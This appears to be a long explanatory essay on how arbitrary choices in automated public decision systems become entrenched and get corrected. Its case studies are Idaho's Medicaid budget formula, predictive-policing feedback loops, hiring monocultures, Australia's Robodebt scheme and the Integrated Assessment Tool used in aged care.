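# Finding and correcting entrenched arbitrary behaviour in publicly deployed AI systems

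## What makes an automated decision arbitrary, and how it becomes entrenched

Public bodies and companies use automated systems to set benefit levels, rank patients, select students, flag people for investigation and answer questions from the public. Each system depends on choices such as a cut-off score, the weight given to one questionnaire answer, or the past cases used to train a model. Many of these choices have sound reasons, but others have none that anybody can state, and they keep determining outcomes for years because records, working habits, later software and court decisions come to depend on them. Correcting such a choice requires someone to notice it, trace it and have the power to change it, and even then the people it has already harmed may still be waiting for redress.

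Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, used a statistical formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. If an assessment recorded "other neurological impairment(s)", the formula lowered the person's budget by $8,095. A high need for help with feeding lowered it by $5,715, and a need for total support with laundry by $4,201. The likely cause, cited in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* (Smuha, 2024), is that several inputs rose and fell together, so the regression behind the formula could not tell their effects apart and gave some of them the wrong sign. The state used the reductions that the regression produced, and it seems that no official ever decided that people with more impairments need less money.

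Here an arbitrary decision means one that rests on a choice for which nobody has given, or could give, an adequate reason, even if staff or software apply that choice consistently. "Public" systems include those that public bodies run or commission and general-purpose systems open to everyone, such as consumer chatbots. These definitions apply whatever technique a system uses. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes software that applies handwritten rules, software that imitates earlier human judgements and software that derives new rules from patterns in data, and it identifies separate dangers in each. Handwritten rules can go wrong in simple ways. In one care assessment, an assessor entered "none" in the field for foot problems when assessing an amputee.

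### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

People who call a decision arbitrary can mean quite different things, and a cure for one complaint may leave the others untouched.

People who call a decision arbitrary are sometimes complaining that it is inconsistent. Two people in the same circumstances get different answers because they applied in different months or because their files went to different caseworkers. That treats them unequally for no reason and stops people from planning around the rules. Written bureaucratic procedure arose partly to prevent this, and software prevents it better because it applies one scheme to every file.

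A scheme can also be consistent without having a reason behind it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers, which does nothing to help the team win. Idaho's formula was arbitrary in the same way. Software doesn't prevent this problem and, if anything, makes it harder to spot, because a rule applied consistently looks from outside like a considered policy.

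Finally, people call power arbitrary when whoever holds it answers to nobody. When budgets fell in Idaho, the state's health department called the reasons trade secrets and refused to disclose the formula, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the ACLU of Idaho's account of the class action it brought for the people affected. Responsibility can also be unclear without anyone deliberately hiding it. Smuha gives the example of Belgian migration law, which lets migrants apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it, a phrase the legislator deliberately left open. To automate that rule, someone would have to decide in advance which circumstances count and which data prove them. It is unclear who would decide this or who would check the list, and a programmer may end up making policy without the authority to do so.

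A decision can be open to one of these complaints but not the others. A lottery for scarce places gives identical people different results, but there may be an excellent reason to hold one. A secret formula may also be well reasoned. The definition above follows the coach in treating the missing reason as central. Secrecy and scattered responsibility matter because they let a missing reason go unnoticed.

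Administrative law in the United States often requires a government rule to pass a rational-basis test, meaning that the rule must help achieve the policy's stated goal. One reason for this requirement is that the state has a monopoly, so a person it refuses cannot go to a competitor. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* quotes a federal judge's March 2016 holding that Idaho's health department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights".

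### One decision and a whole sector

Private firms face no general test of this kind. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue by elimination that an arbitrary decision by an employer or a lender usually does not, on its own, wrong the person who receives it.

A decision might be called arbitrary because it was unpredictable, because it followed no rules, or because it was unreasonable. An applicant may have a claim to predictable treatment if an employer advertised certain criteria and she relied on them, but then the wrong is that the employer broke a promise. The complaint that a decision followed no rules is weak against an algorithm, because an algorithm is a rule. That leaves the complaint that the decision was unreasonable, which depends on whose interests set the standard. If a lender had a duty to act for the good of the public or the borrower, the wrong would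 be breaching that duty, and arbitrariness would be irrelevant. So the standard has to be the lender's own aims. On this reading, a decision is arbitrary when the lender uses a screening tool that serves those aims badly.

One mistaken refusal does not show that, because every tool errs. The borrower would have to show that the evidence favoured a better tool across many cases. Even if she could, her complaint would be that the bank owed her a duty to pursue its own profits more competently, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. Refusing someone because of her race does wrong her, but the wrong comes from the bad reason. The refusal may not even be arbitrary, since such a reason can serve the firm's aims.

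*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues against this conclusion. Few people would tolerate an employer who chose applicants by tossing a coin, and the chapter attributes this to respect. When the stakes are high, it argues, decision-makers owe the people affected some justification, even if those people could apply elsewhere. The dispute matters less than it might seem for public bodies, because the state does have a duty to act for the public good, and on Creel and Hellman's own argument, breaching such a duty is a wrong, whatever one calls it.

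Creel and Hellman's answer depends on scale. A hiring manager who interviews only candidates in purple shoelaces is a nuisance, but the rest can apply to another firm. Machine-learning models easily pick up accidental patterns like this. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because photographers often catch wolves in winter. If every employer buys the same screening software with such a flaw, it rejects the same people everywhere. Using different vendors may not prevent this, since vendors who train on the same few datasets can reproduce the same flaw. Being shut out of work or credit altogether is a serious harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary tool has none, not even its owner's profit, and Creel and Hellman add that profit may not suffice where the harm is bad enough. To make decisions less uniform, they propose that firms choose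 at random, for each decision, among models that are about equally accurate overall but decide differently for some individuals. Researchers call the existence of such models predictive multiplicity.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a sector in which everyone uses one algorithm (a monoculture) leaves as many people without work as one with many algorithms (a polyculture). If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people miss out either way. When firms share a ranking, the first hires its favourite and the next hires the runner-up, because the favourite is off the market. In their smallest example, two firms hire in turn from three candidates. A shared ranking can take six orders, and any given candidate comes last and misses out in two of them, or one third. Two separate rankings can combine in 36 ways, and the same candidate misses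 out in twelve, also one third. Under polyculture, a person can even rank second with every firm and go jobless if each firm has a different favourite.

Hedden and Raghavan take a concern about information more seriously. Firms that share an algorithm share its blind spots, and a good candidate it underrates early on may never get the chance to prove it wrong. In their simulations of firms hiring from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, separate algorithms did better than one shared algorithm of the same quality. A single system that pooled all the separate algorithms' information did at least as well as the separate algorithms, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

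Their reply on exclusion depends on a fixed number of places, as they acknowledge. If firms instead hired everyone above a set score, an applicant would have better odds with many algorithms than with one, but they set that case aside because it also increases the number of jobs. Many public systems work this way. Everyone who meets the rule for a disability budget or a student grant receives one, however many qualify. A wrong coefficient can therefore lower one person's budget without raising anyone else's, and the claimant has no second agency with a different formula to turn to. Organs and university places are closer to jobs, because someone else receives what the excluded person lost. A fault in allocating them changes who loses out but not how many people do.

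*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, including Creel, June 2026) provides evidence from a real sector. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play a set of online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Private hiring falls outside "public" as defined above, but these records let researchers follow the same person through decisions at many employers.

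Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance predicts. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4% is about twenty people. The result for four applications is more reliable, because 35,712 people made that many, and 10% of them were rejected every time. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, which would give roughly 3% if the four decisions were independent. The researchers' baseline, which uses the actual rejection rate for each position, also predicted fewer people rejected every time than they observed, at every number of applications. They found no such excess in data from an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Part of the explanation is that the company stores a person's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor set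 of results can affect many applications.

Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But real people do not apply for every job. When the simulation included only positions linked to those a person had actually sought, it took 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them to below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

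Auditing such a system only in aggregate can miss disparities in individual jobs. American regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate falls below four fifths of the highest group's rate. In the same records, every racial group in the study met that threshold when all positions were combined, but 10.6% of the individual positions showed a statistically significant shortfall for Black applicants.

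These results are only weak direct evidence against Hedden and Raghavan, because their argument is about who ends up employed and the data stop at the screening stage. The researchers also had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so some of those whom every model rejected may have suited none of the jobs. Still, the correlation is hard to dispute, and it means that a second application screened by the same vendor's models gets a less independent assessment than the applicant would suppose.

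### How a choice becomes entrenched

A choice becomes entrenched when data, staff, later systems or law come to depend on it, making it harder to notice or reverse. This can start with a difference as small as two in a ledger.

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape the data that people later use to run, judge or retrain it. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by accident one starts with 10 recorded offences and the other with 12. A rule sends the only patrol to the district with the higher record, and the patrol finds 20 offences a year wherever it goes. After one year the record is 10 against 32, and after five years it is 10 against 112. An official who opens the file then sees eleven times as much crime in one district as in the other, and the rule appears to have been right every year. The file contains nothing that would reveal the mistake, because no patrol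 has visited the district with the lower record since the start.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) provides the formal model behind the example, building on a simulation of drug policing in Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016). The model treats the police record as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each district. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that colour and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. Unlike the rule above, this still sends some patrols to the district with the shorter record, but that doesn't help much. With equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols settles at a random value from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. Starting counts of 12 and 10 give the first district 55% of patrols on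 average, with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. More years of data do not pull the share towards the correct 50%, because the distribution does not depend on the true crime rate.

The problem is worse when two districts have different crime rates. If a patrol finds a crime with probability p in one district and q in the other, the long-run share x of patrols in the first district must satisfy (q − p)x² + (p − q)x = 0. The only solutions are 0 and 1, and the stable one sends every patrol to the district with more crime, even if the rates are as close as 10% and 11%.

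Including crimes that residents report weakens this loop but doesn't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the data. If a district gets 90% of the patrols, the system discards 90% of the offences that patrols discover there before it updates the record. In a simulation with Oakland figures, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols. The ordinary urn sent it all of them, and the repaired urn sent it about the right share. The method assumes that patrол discoveries and residents' reports both track real crime, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that there is good evidence against this.

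One system's outputs can also end up in another system's training data or rules. Smuha points out that categories a model has derived from data can later become fixed premises in rule-based software. In hiring, pymetrics trains each client's model on at least 50 people who already do the job. Once some of those employees have been hired through an earlier pymetrics model, whatever that model favoured becomes evidence of what good staff look like. The effects of a reward signal in chatbot training can carry over in a similar way if one model's text is used to train the next.

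Staff also come to rely on the system's results. Many American communities have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to rank homeless people for housing help, and a score of 8 or more makes a person eligible for permanent supportive housing. Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that communities appear to follow the scoring guidelines when they match people to housing. Officials can often override a system's result in a particular case, but Smuha lists several things that discourage them: targets for speed, the extra justification they may have to write, too little knowledge of the system to challenge it, and a general deference to mathematics. Indiana's caseworkers had even less room to intervene. Under a plan the state launched in 2006, its automated welfare checks treated a missed phone call as a refusal to cooperate and denied the claim, and caseworkers could not easily correct this.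 If an agency works like this for long enough, the people who knew how to assess a claim by hand retire or move on. Their successors would struggle to say what the correct decision should have been, and would be even less likely to notice that the software had got it wrong.

Money already spent also helps keep bad formulas in use. Managers who bought the software and defended it in public may find it hard to abandon, even though keeping it recovers none of the money. Changing a formula also creates real work. When the VI-SPDAT questionnaire moved to a second version, the maximum score for single adults fell from 20 points to 17, and anyone who wanted to compare old scores with new ones had to convert them first. The questionnaire dates from 2013, but OrgCode, one of its makers, did not announce until December 2020 that communities should phase it out in favour of something better.

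Legal deadlines can also entrench arbitrary decisions. A person who disagrees with an official decision usually has a limited time to appeal, after which the decision stands even if it is wrong. This finality lets agencies and citizens plan, but it works badly when the fault lies in a rule. Suppose a formula wrongly cuts 1,000 budgets and 20 people appeal in time. If a court strikes down the formula, those 20 people benefit, but the other 980 decisions may stay in force unless somebody with the power to reopen them does so. Until then, the agency can point out that 980 people never complained.

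### Three levels and four steps

These dependencies exist at technical, organisational and institutional levels. The technical level includes parameters, data and models. The organisational level includes staff, their targets and procedures, and contracts with suppliers. The institutional level includes legislation, courts, appeal deadlines and outside overseers. A repair at one level may not reach the others. If an engineer filters the inputs to the patrol rule, officers will still have the same sense of which district is dangerous, and any convictions that followed from the patrols will remain.

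Correction takes four steps. First, someone receives a signal that something is wrong. Second, diagnosis traces the signal to the choice that caused the fault. Third, a person or body with the authority to change that choice does so. Fourth, retrospective repair finds the people the fault has already affected and restores what they lost. A correction channel is any route by which a sign of error can reach someone able to change the system, such as a monitor, a complaint, an audit, an appeal or a court case. The detection lag is the time between a fault entering use and someone able to act recognising it.

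People in Idaho could see that their budgets had fallen, but the fault was hard to diagnose while the formula stayed secret. It took a federal injunction, which an appeals court upheld in 2015, to stop the cuts and make the state publish its method, and the litigation revealed the backward coefficients. A judge turned out to have the authority to demand better safeguards. A class action suited the fault because it challenged the formula itself. If each person had appealed alone and won, that would have been case-level correction, which changes the outcome for one person and leaves the rule as it was. Rule-level correction changes the rule, parameter or model that produced the outcome, and an agency can grant individual appeals for years without doing this.

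## Robodebt: appeals that corrected single debts and left the rule in place

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated debt-collection scheme known as Robodebt. The department estimated welfare recipients' earnings from tax records, concluded that many had under-reported what they earned, and demanded repayment. An appeals tribunal rejected these estimates in hundreds of cases. The department didn't appeal, and it kept estimating everyone else's earnings the same way.

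According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars against about 433,000 people. The government collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that a later government set up, revealed much of the internal history.

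### How averaging produced false debts

Under Australian social security law, a person's payment for a fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The department had people's own fortnightly reports, and the tax office could supply a total for the year. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of six people connected with the scheme, describes how the department spread a person's yearly employment income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared this average with the income they had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked them to show that they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded repayment.

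Suppose someone earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Their yearly income is $19,500, so averaging assigns $750 to every fortnight, including those without work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150 (a simplified version of the real taper), an income of $750 lowers it by $300. Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of $3,900 for a person who owes nothing.

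The same $3,900 would be correct for someone who earned $750 every fortnight, claimed in 13 of them and reported no income. Both people have the same yearly total, so nobody can tell them apart from the tax record alone. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone on benefits all year who earns $300 every second fortnight and nothing in between should lose $75 of benefit in each fortnight with earnings, but their average of $150 implies no loss.

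Few recipients had the steady income that the method assumed. Professor Whiteford analysed government data and found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones and that many people were on payments for only part of a year, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. In 2014, Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations, and just over 95% of them differed, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure includes small discrepancies as well as large ones.

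Averaging had a legitimate use before Robodebt. Staff used it seldom, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. The new scheme averaged income without that evidence. Officials defended it by pointing out that the department had always averaged, and in late 2016 and 2017 they kept calling averaging a "last resort". A practice that made sense for a few people with regular pay thus helped to entrench the same calculation for hundreds of thousands whose pay nobody had checked.

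The department often used the last resort because many people never replied. In a pilot with 2,600 recipients in May and June 2015, about 60% did not respond, far more than officials had assumed when they costed the scheme. Debts could go back to 2010–11, so people who wanted to reply might need five-year-old payslips. The department collected debts by taking deductions from later benefits, seizing tax refunds and recovering money from bank accounts.

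### Warnings inside the government

The first objection came in late 2014, before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was separate from Human Services and responsible for benefits law and policy, advised that a debt derived from averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 a Social Services official strongly advised a deputy secretary against the proposal. Human Services responded by removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from its draft. The brief that Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed in February still included a statement that the law would have to change. Officials left this out of the March submission to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee and wrote that there would be no change in how the department assessed income. The committee approved the proposal on 25 March, in a package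 that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

The Royal Commission concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he never asked why the legal position had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled officials in the other department while they prepared the submission, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison.

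Lawyers had identified the fault, and a minister able to act on it had signed a document that mentioned it, months before the first debt. On a strict reading, the detection lag was therefore zero. The government knew about the fault but failed to act on it for the next four years and four months.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, found the fault independently while working on files. In early 2016 she told her supervisor, an internal help desk and then her director that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy or calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. The same day, Campbell assured staff by email that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income and calculated debts. The Royal Commission found that this statement was false and that Campbell had failed to engage with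 Taylor's concerns.

By then there was also a public outcry, which had grown in December 2016. The department paused the system in January 2017, and Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, ordered improvements. Staff now had to complete a manual step before they calculated a debt by averaging, and for about six months the department suspended averaging for people who had received a first letter but had not finished the review. The Australian Council of Social Service, which speaks for welfare charities, had objected to averaging and to making recipients disprove their debts. The Royal Commission found that Tudge addressed some of the council's complaints about implementation but did nothing about these two objections. It also faulted him for using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

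The public argument got stuck on figures that didn't measure how many debts were correct. The department reported that about 80% of the first letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. But the 80% included averaged debts, which people could receive if they failed to answer.

The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them. It accepted that officials may have reviewed the individual cases, but found that neither department had then reviewed how it raised debts.

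### An ombudsman and a tribunal

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, which investigates federal agencies, opened an inquiry on its own initiative in early 2017. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating in line with legislation and policy. According to the Royal Commission, officials at Social Services had told the office that the 2014 legal advice concerned an earlier, different proposal, and had withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that this was untrue. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but that there was too little admissible evidence to prove a criminal offence.

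This correction channel failed, and it also made averaging easier to defend. The government had previously had only its own assertion that averaging was lawful, but from April 2017 it could also cite an independent investigator.

Meanwhile, individual recipients were winning at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* describes this kind of review as simpler and more approachable than going to court, but still binding on the agency. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was an unlawful way to raise a debt, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 decisions, from 2016 onwards, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. The commission also counted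 114 that accepted averaging, and noted that these did not consider the legal provisions that might have made it unlawful.

People who got that far won the point nearly four times out of five. But the 431 decisions amount to only about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. Each corrected a single case. Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning", in the Royal Commission's words, and kept averaging income.

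It could do this quietly because the tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal by either department would have taken the case to the second tier and made the findings public. By not appealing, the government gave up only one debt and avoided a loss that could have put the whole scheme at risk. The rulings also did not necessarily reach the officials who needed them. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she never read a 2017 tribunal decision that the debts had no legal force.

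The Royal Commission recommended that both departments have systems for bringing significant rulings to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier decisions on important points of social security law. These measures would make an unfavourable ruling harder to miss, though an agency could still disregard it.

Carney's rulings eventually had an indirect effect. The tribunal did not renew his position in September 2017. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. In 2018 he published a journal article criticising the scheme. That article and another tribunal ruling prompted Social Services to consult a law firm, which concluded in draft advice in August 2018 that the averaging was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior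 legal adviser, reached a similar view thirteen months after the draft advice.

### How the rule ended

In 2019 the dispute moved to the Federal Court in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a test case on whether the government could lawfully rely on averaging at all. After a private tribunal ruling against it, the government could drop that one debt and carry on as before, but a public court case about its legal powers was much harder to contain. According to Justice Beach, the government had, by its "own confession", no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reports that the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising such debts, and decided in 2020 to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

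Accounts differ on what stopped the scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* credits a Federal Court finding in late 2019. The National Anti-Corruption Commission dates the end to shortly after the Solicitor-General's advice in September 2019. The two events came within about two months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. The Solicitor-General's advice repeated the substance of what lawyers at Social Services had written five years earlier, but it came from a more senior lawyer while the government was defending the scheme in court.

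### Refunds, compensation and a second settlement

A class action for people the scheme had already harmed began on 19 November 2019. In June 2021, the court approved a settlement of about $112 million, on top of the refunds. The claimants had alleged that the government knew it was acting unlawfully, but many of the relevant documents were still secret.

The Royal Commission sat from August 2022 to July 2023, after the averaging had ended. It published thousands of documents that gave the claimants grounds to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew their conduct was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied in September 2024 to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The government agreed to a new settlement, which Justice Beach approved on 23 June 2026. It provides up to $475 million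 in compensation, more than four times the earlier sum, plus legal and administrative costs.

Claimants whose money the government took can usually choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving loss. Those who repaid nothing, or who really owed at least as much as they repaid, can receive $1,000 if they show that the false debt harmed them. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which caps compensation for psychiatric injury at $50,000. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. It pays nothing to people who received a letter about a discrepancy and then supplied their own income figures, because the department never raised an averaged debt against them.

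About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the programme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. Those who registered are fewer than a third of the people who had unlawful debts. People who missed the final deadline in May 2026 receive nothing from this settlement, and any compensation left over goes back to the government. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments, and mid-2028 for the first individually assessed ones, 13 years after the scheme began.

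Paying the compensation also required new legislation. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* explains that, under the ordinary rules, the government could have taxed the payments, recovered part of them, or counted them as income and cut the recipients' benefits. Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill in one week, from 10 to 17 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). The government prioritised the exemptions from benefit rules and recovery, and planned to legislate the tax exemption by mid-2027.

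### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

Two of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern automated decisions in general. In recommendation 17.1, the Commission asked the government to consider legislating for a consistent framework for automation in public services. It said that wherever an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review, the agency's website should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. In recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit the technical aspects of such systems, as well as their fairness, bias and usability.

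These measures might not have stopped Robodebt. Recipients could already ask for a review, and hundreds did so successfully. Publishing the business rules in 2015 would have helped more, since anyone who had done casual work could have spotted the flaw. But the averaging was public knowledge by January 2017 and continued for almost three more years. An auditor could have checked a sample of debts against payslips without waiting for an appeal, but the Ombudsman's experience suggests that an auditor also needs the power to obtain documents that officials do not want to release. The Royal Commission recommended giving the Ombudsman stronger powers of this kind and placing a legal duty on officials to assist. Recommendation 17.2 does not mention a power to order changes.

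The government committed only to consider legislation and the monitoring body. In November 2024 it began a public consultation by publishing the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024). The department had found 46 provisions in Acts of Parliament that authorised automated decisions, including the social security provision, which dates from 2001. Only some of the provisions included safeguards. The department planned to consider the monitoring body only after work on the legal framework.

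In January 2026 Australia's information commissioner published a review of the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. None had published a policy on how it used the technology. In July 2026 the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies.

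Automation kept expanding while that work went on. As introduced, a 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities, allowed computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", meaning decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that people would find such decisions harder to challenge. Parliament has since passed the bill, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (*The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*).

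On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill to create the missing framework. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she cites an aged care assessment tool that the Ombudsman had been investigating and whose results staff could not override. The bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, give people a quick right to review, and require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with a power to override them. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement both recommendations and that the government had still made no commitment to safeguards. The second point is fair if a promise to develop a framework does not count as a commitment. Overrides and reviews would correct one case at a time, as the tribunal did, so correcting a bad rule would depend more on the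 disclosure duties and on whoever does the auditing.

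## Australia's aged care assessment tool: complaints, overrides and an ombudsman

Robodebt ended once the government could no longer claim a lawful basis for averaging. Six years later Australia introduced an algorithm that is harder to challenge on legal grounds, because the government wrote most of its criteria into law. Since 1 November 2025 the Integrated Assessment Tool has set how much publicly funded help older people can get at home, under a programme called Support at Home. An assessor questions the person, enters the answers, and must then accept the funding level the algorithm produces, even if it looks wrong.

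### From answers to a funding level

In February 2021 a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into Aged Care Quality and Safety, recommended that the government merge two assessment programmes, and the health department built the tool for the merged system. Assessors are typically nurses or allied health workers, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site, and they work in people's homes or by phone. According to the user guide, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care*, they record why the person is being assessed, what support the person already has, their health and how well they function, and a support plan. Where relevant, they also use some of 11 clinically validated instruments.

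The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a heavily redacted set of emails and briefings released under freedom-of-information law, describe how the algorithm treats these answers. For a hypothetical 84-year-old woman who can't shower without help, the algorithm begins with her functional abilities, meaning what she can do for herself. It then considers how well her needs are already met, for example by a daughter who comes every morning. Finally, it allows for "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. The result is one of eight levels of Support at Home funding, a place in a separate programme for more basic help, or a finding that she is ineligible. Another algorithm assigns her a priority category for Support at Home.

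Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 defines the criteria for each funding level. But on 19 October 2025, thirteen days before the launch, an official pointed out in an email that the Rules spell out only the layers for abilities and met needs. The Rules omit the regression equations used for the compounding factors. Idaho's backward coefficients also came from a regression, and they stayed hidden until a court made the state publish its method. Nothing suggests that the Australian equations contain a similar mistake, but people outside the department had no way to check.

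The same official wrote that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model", and that the department had taken the same approach to publishing its residential care funding algorithm. That precedent is not a reason to keep the equations out of the Rules.

### How assessors lost the override

The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, about a year and a half before the change took effect. At the time of the decision, the evidence for the algorithm was largely a three-month trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments.

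The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the trial data. The review covered whether the data were fit for building a classification system, but not the department's modelling or whether the algorithm would perform well enough to remove the human from funding decisions. The reviewers mainly had in mind a system that would run alongside human decisions in 2024–25, and they thought it prudent to run any such system for a while before it determined anyone's funding. They understood that the department would test the model substantially and use the results to help decide how far a human kept final responsibility. They urged the department not to rely solely on their opinion and to validate the data further.

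Some of the data were sparse. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because most people didn't meet the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them of their importance. An algorithm built on these data therefore uses less information about people with dementia than one would expect from the figure of 22,002.

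Officials settled the details in the last weeks before the launch. In mid-October 2025 they exchanged emails about the legal limits of the override and scenarios in which an assessor might want to use it. The department redacted the scenarios before releasing the emails. It planned to send out a revised manual on 31 October, the day before the new law took effect, with talking points for calls to the organisations that employ assessors. Assessors could still override the algorithm to recommend short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in residential care, but they could not move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

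The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* contrasts this with the department's earlier workforce guide and reports that section 5.7.7 of the new manual expressly forbids such overrides. The publication also asked the department why it had made the change and whether it would release the algorithm's specifications. A spokesperson said there was not enough time to respond that day.

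In its talking points, the department said assessors could not depart from the algorithm in November 2025 because section 81-10 was prescriptive and left no room for a different result. To explain why the government had written the law that way, officials pointed to "consistent and equitable outcomes". They also prepared an answer to the question of how anyone would know the algorithm was right when, in the words of the talking points, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested reply was that the department had built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments and would monitor and update it. According to the talking points, assessors would not be able to override it for First Nations people, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

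The software still had an override button, and anyone who pressed it had to give a reason. From 1 November the department planned to monitor its use. It would raise overrides outside the guidance with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. The department's guidance therefore handled these overrides as a compliance problem, although they could have shown where clinicians thought the algorithm was failing.

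### Complaints from assessors, families and politicians

On 27 November 2025, less than four weeks after the launch, HelloCare reported criticism from frontline workers. The department replied that the tool was not artificial intelligence but a process based on published rules, though this distinction makes no difference to someone with too little funding.

On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Sam Rae, the Minister for Aged Care and Seniors, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, 2026). Rae answered that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors*, 2026). Assessors did still provide the input, but Ryan was asking about the output, which they could no longer change.

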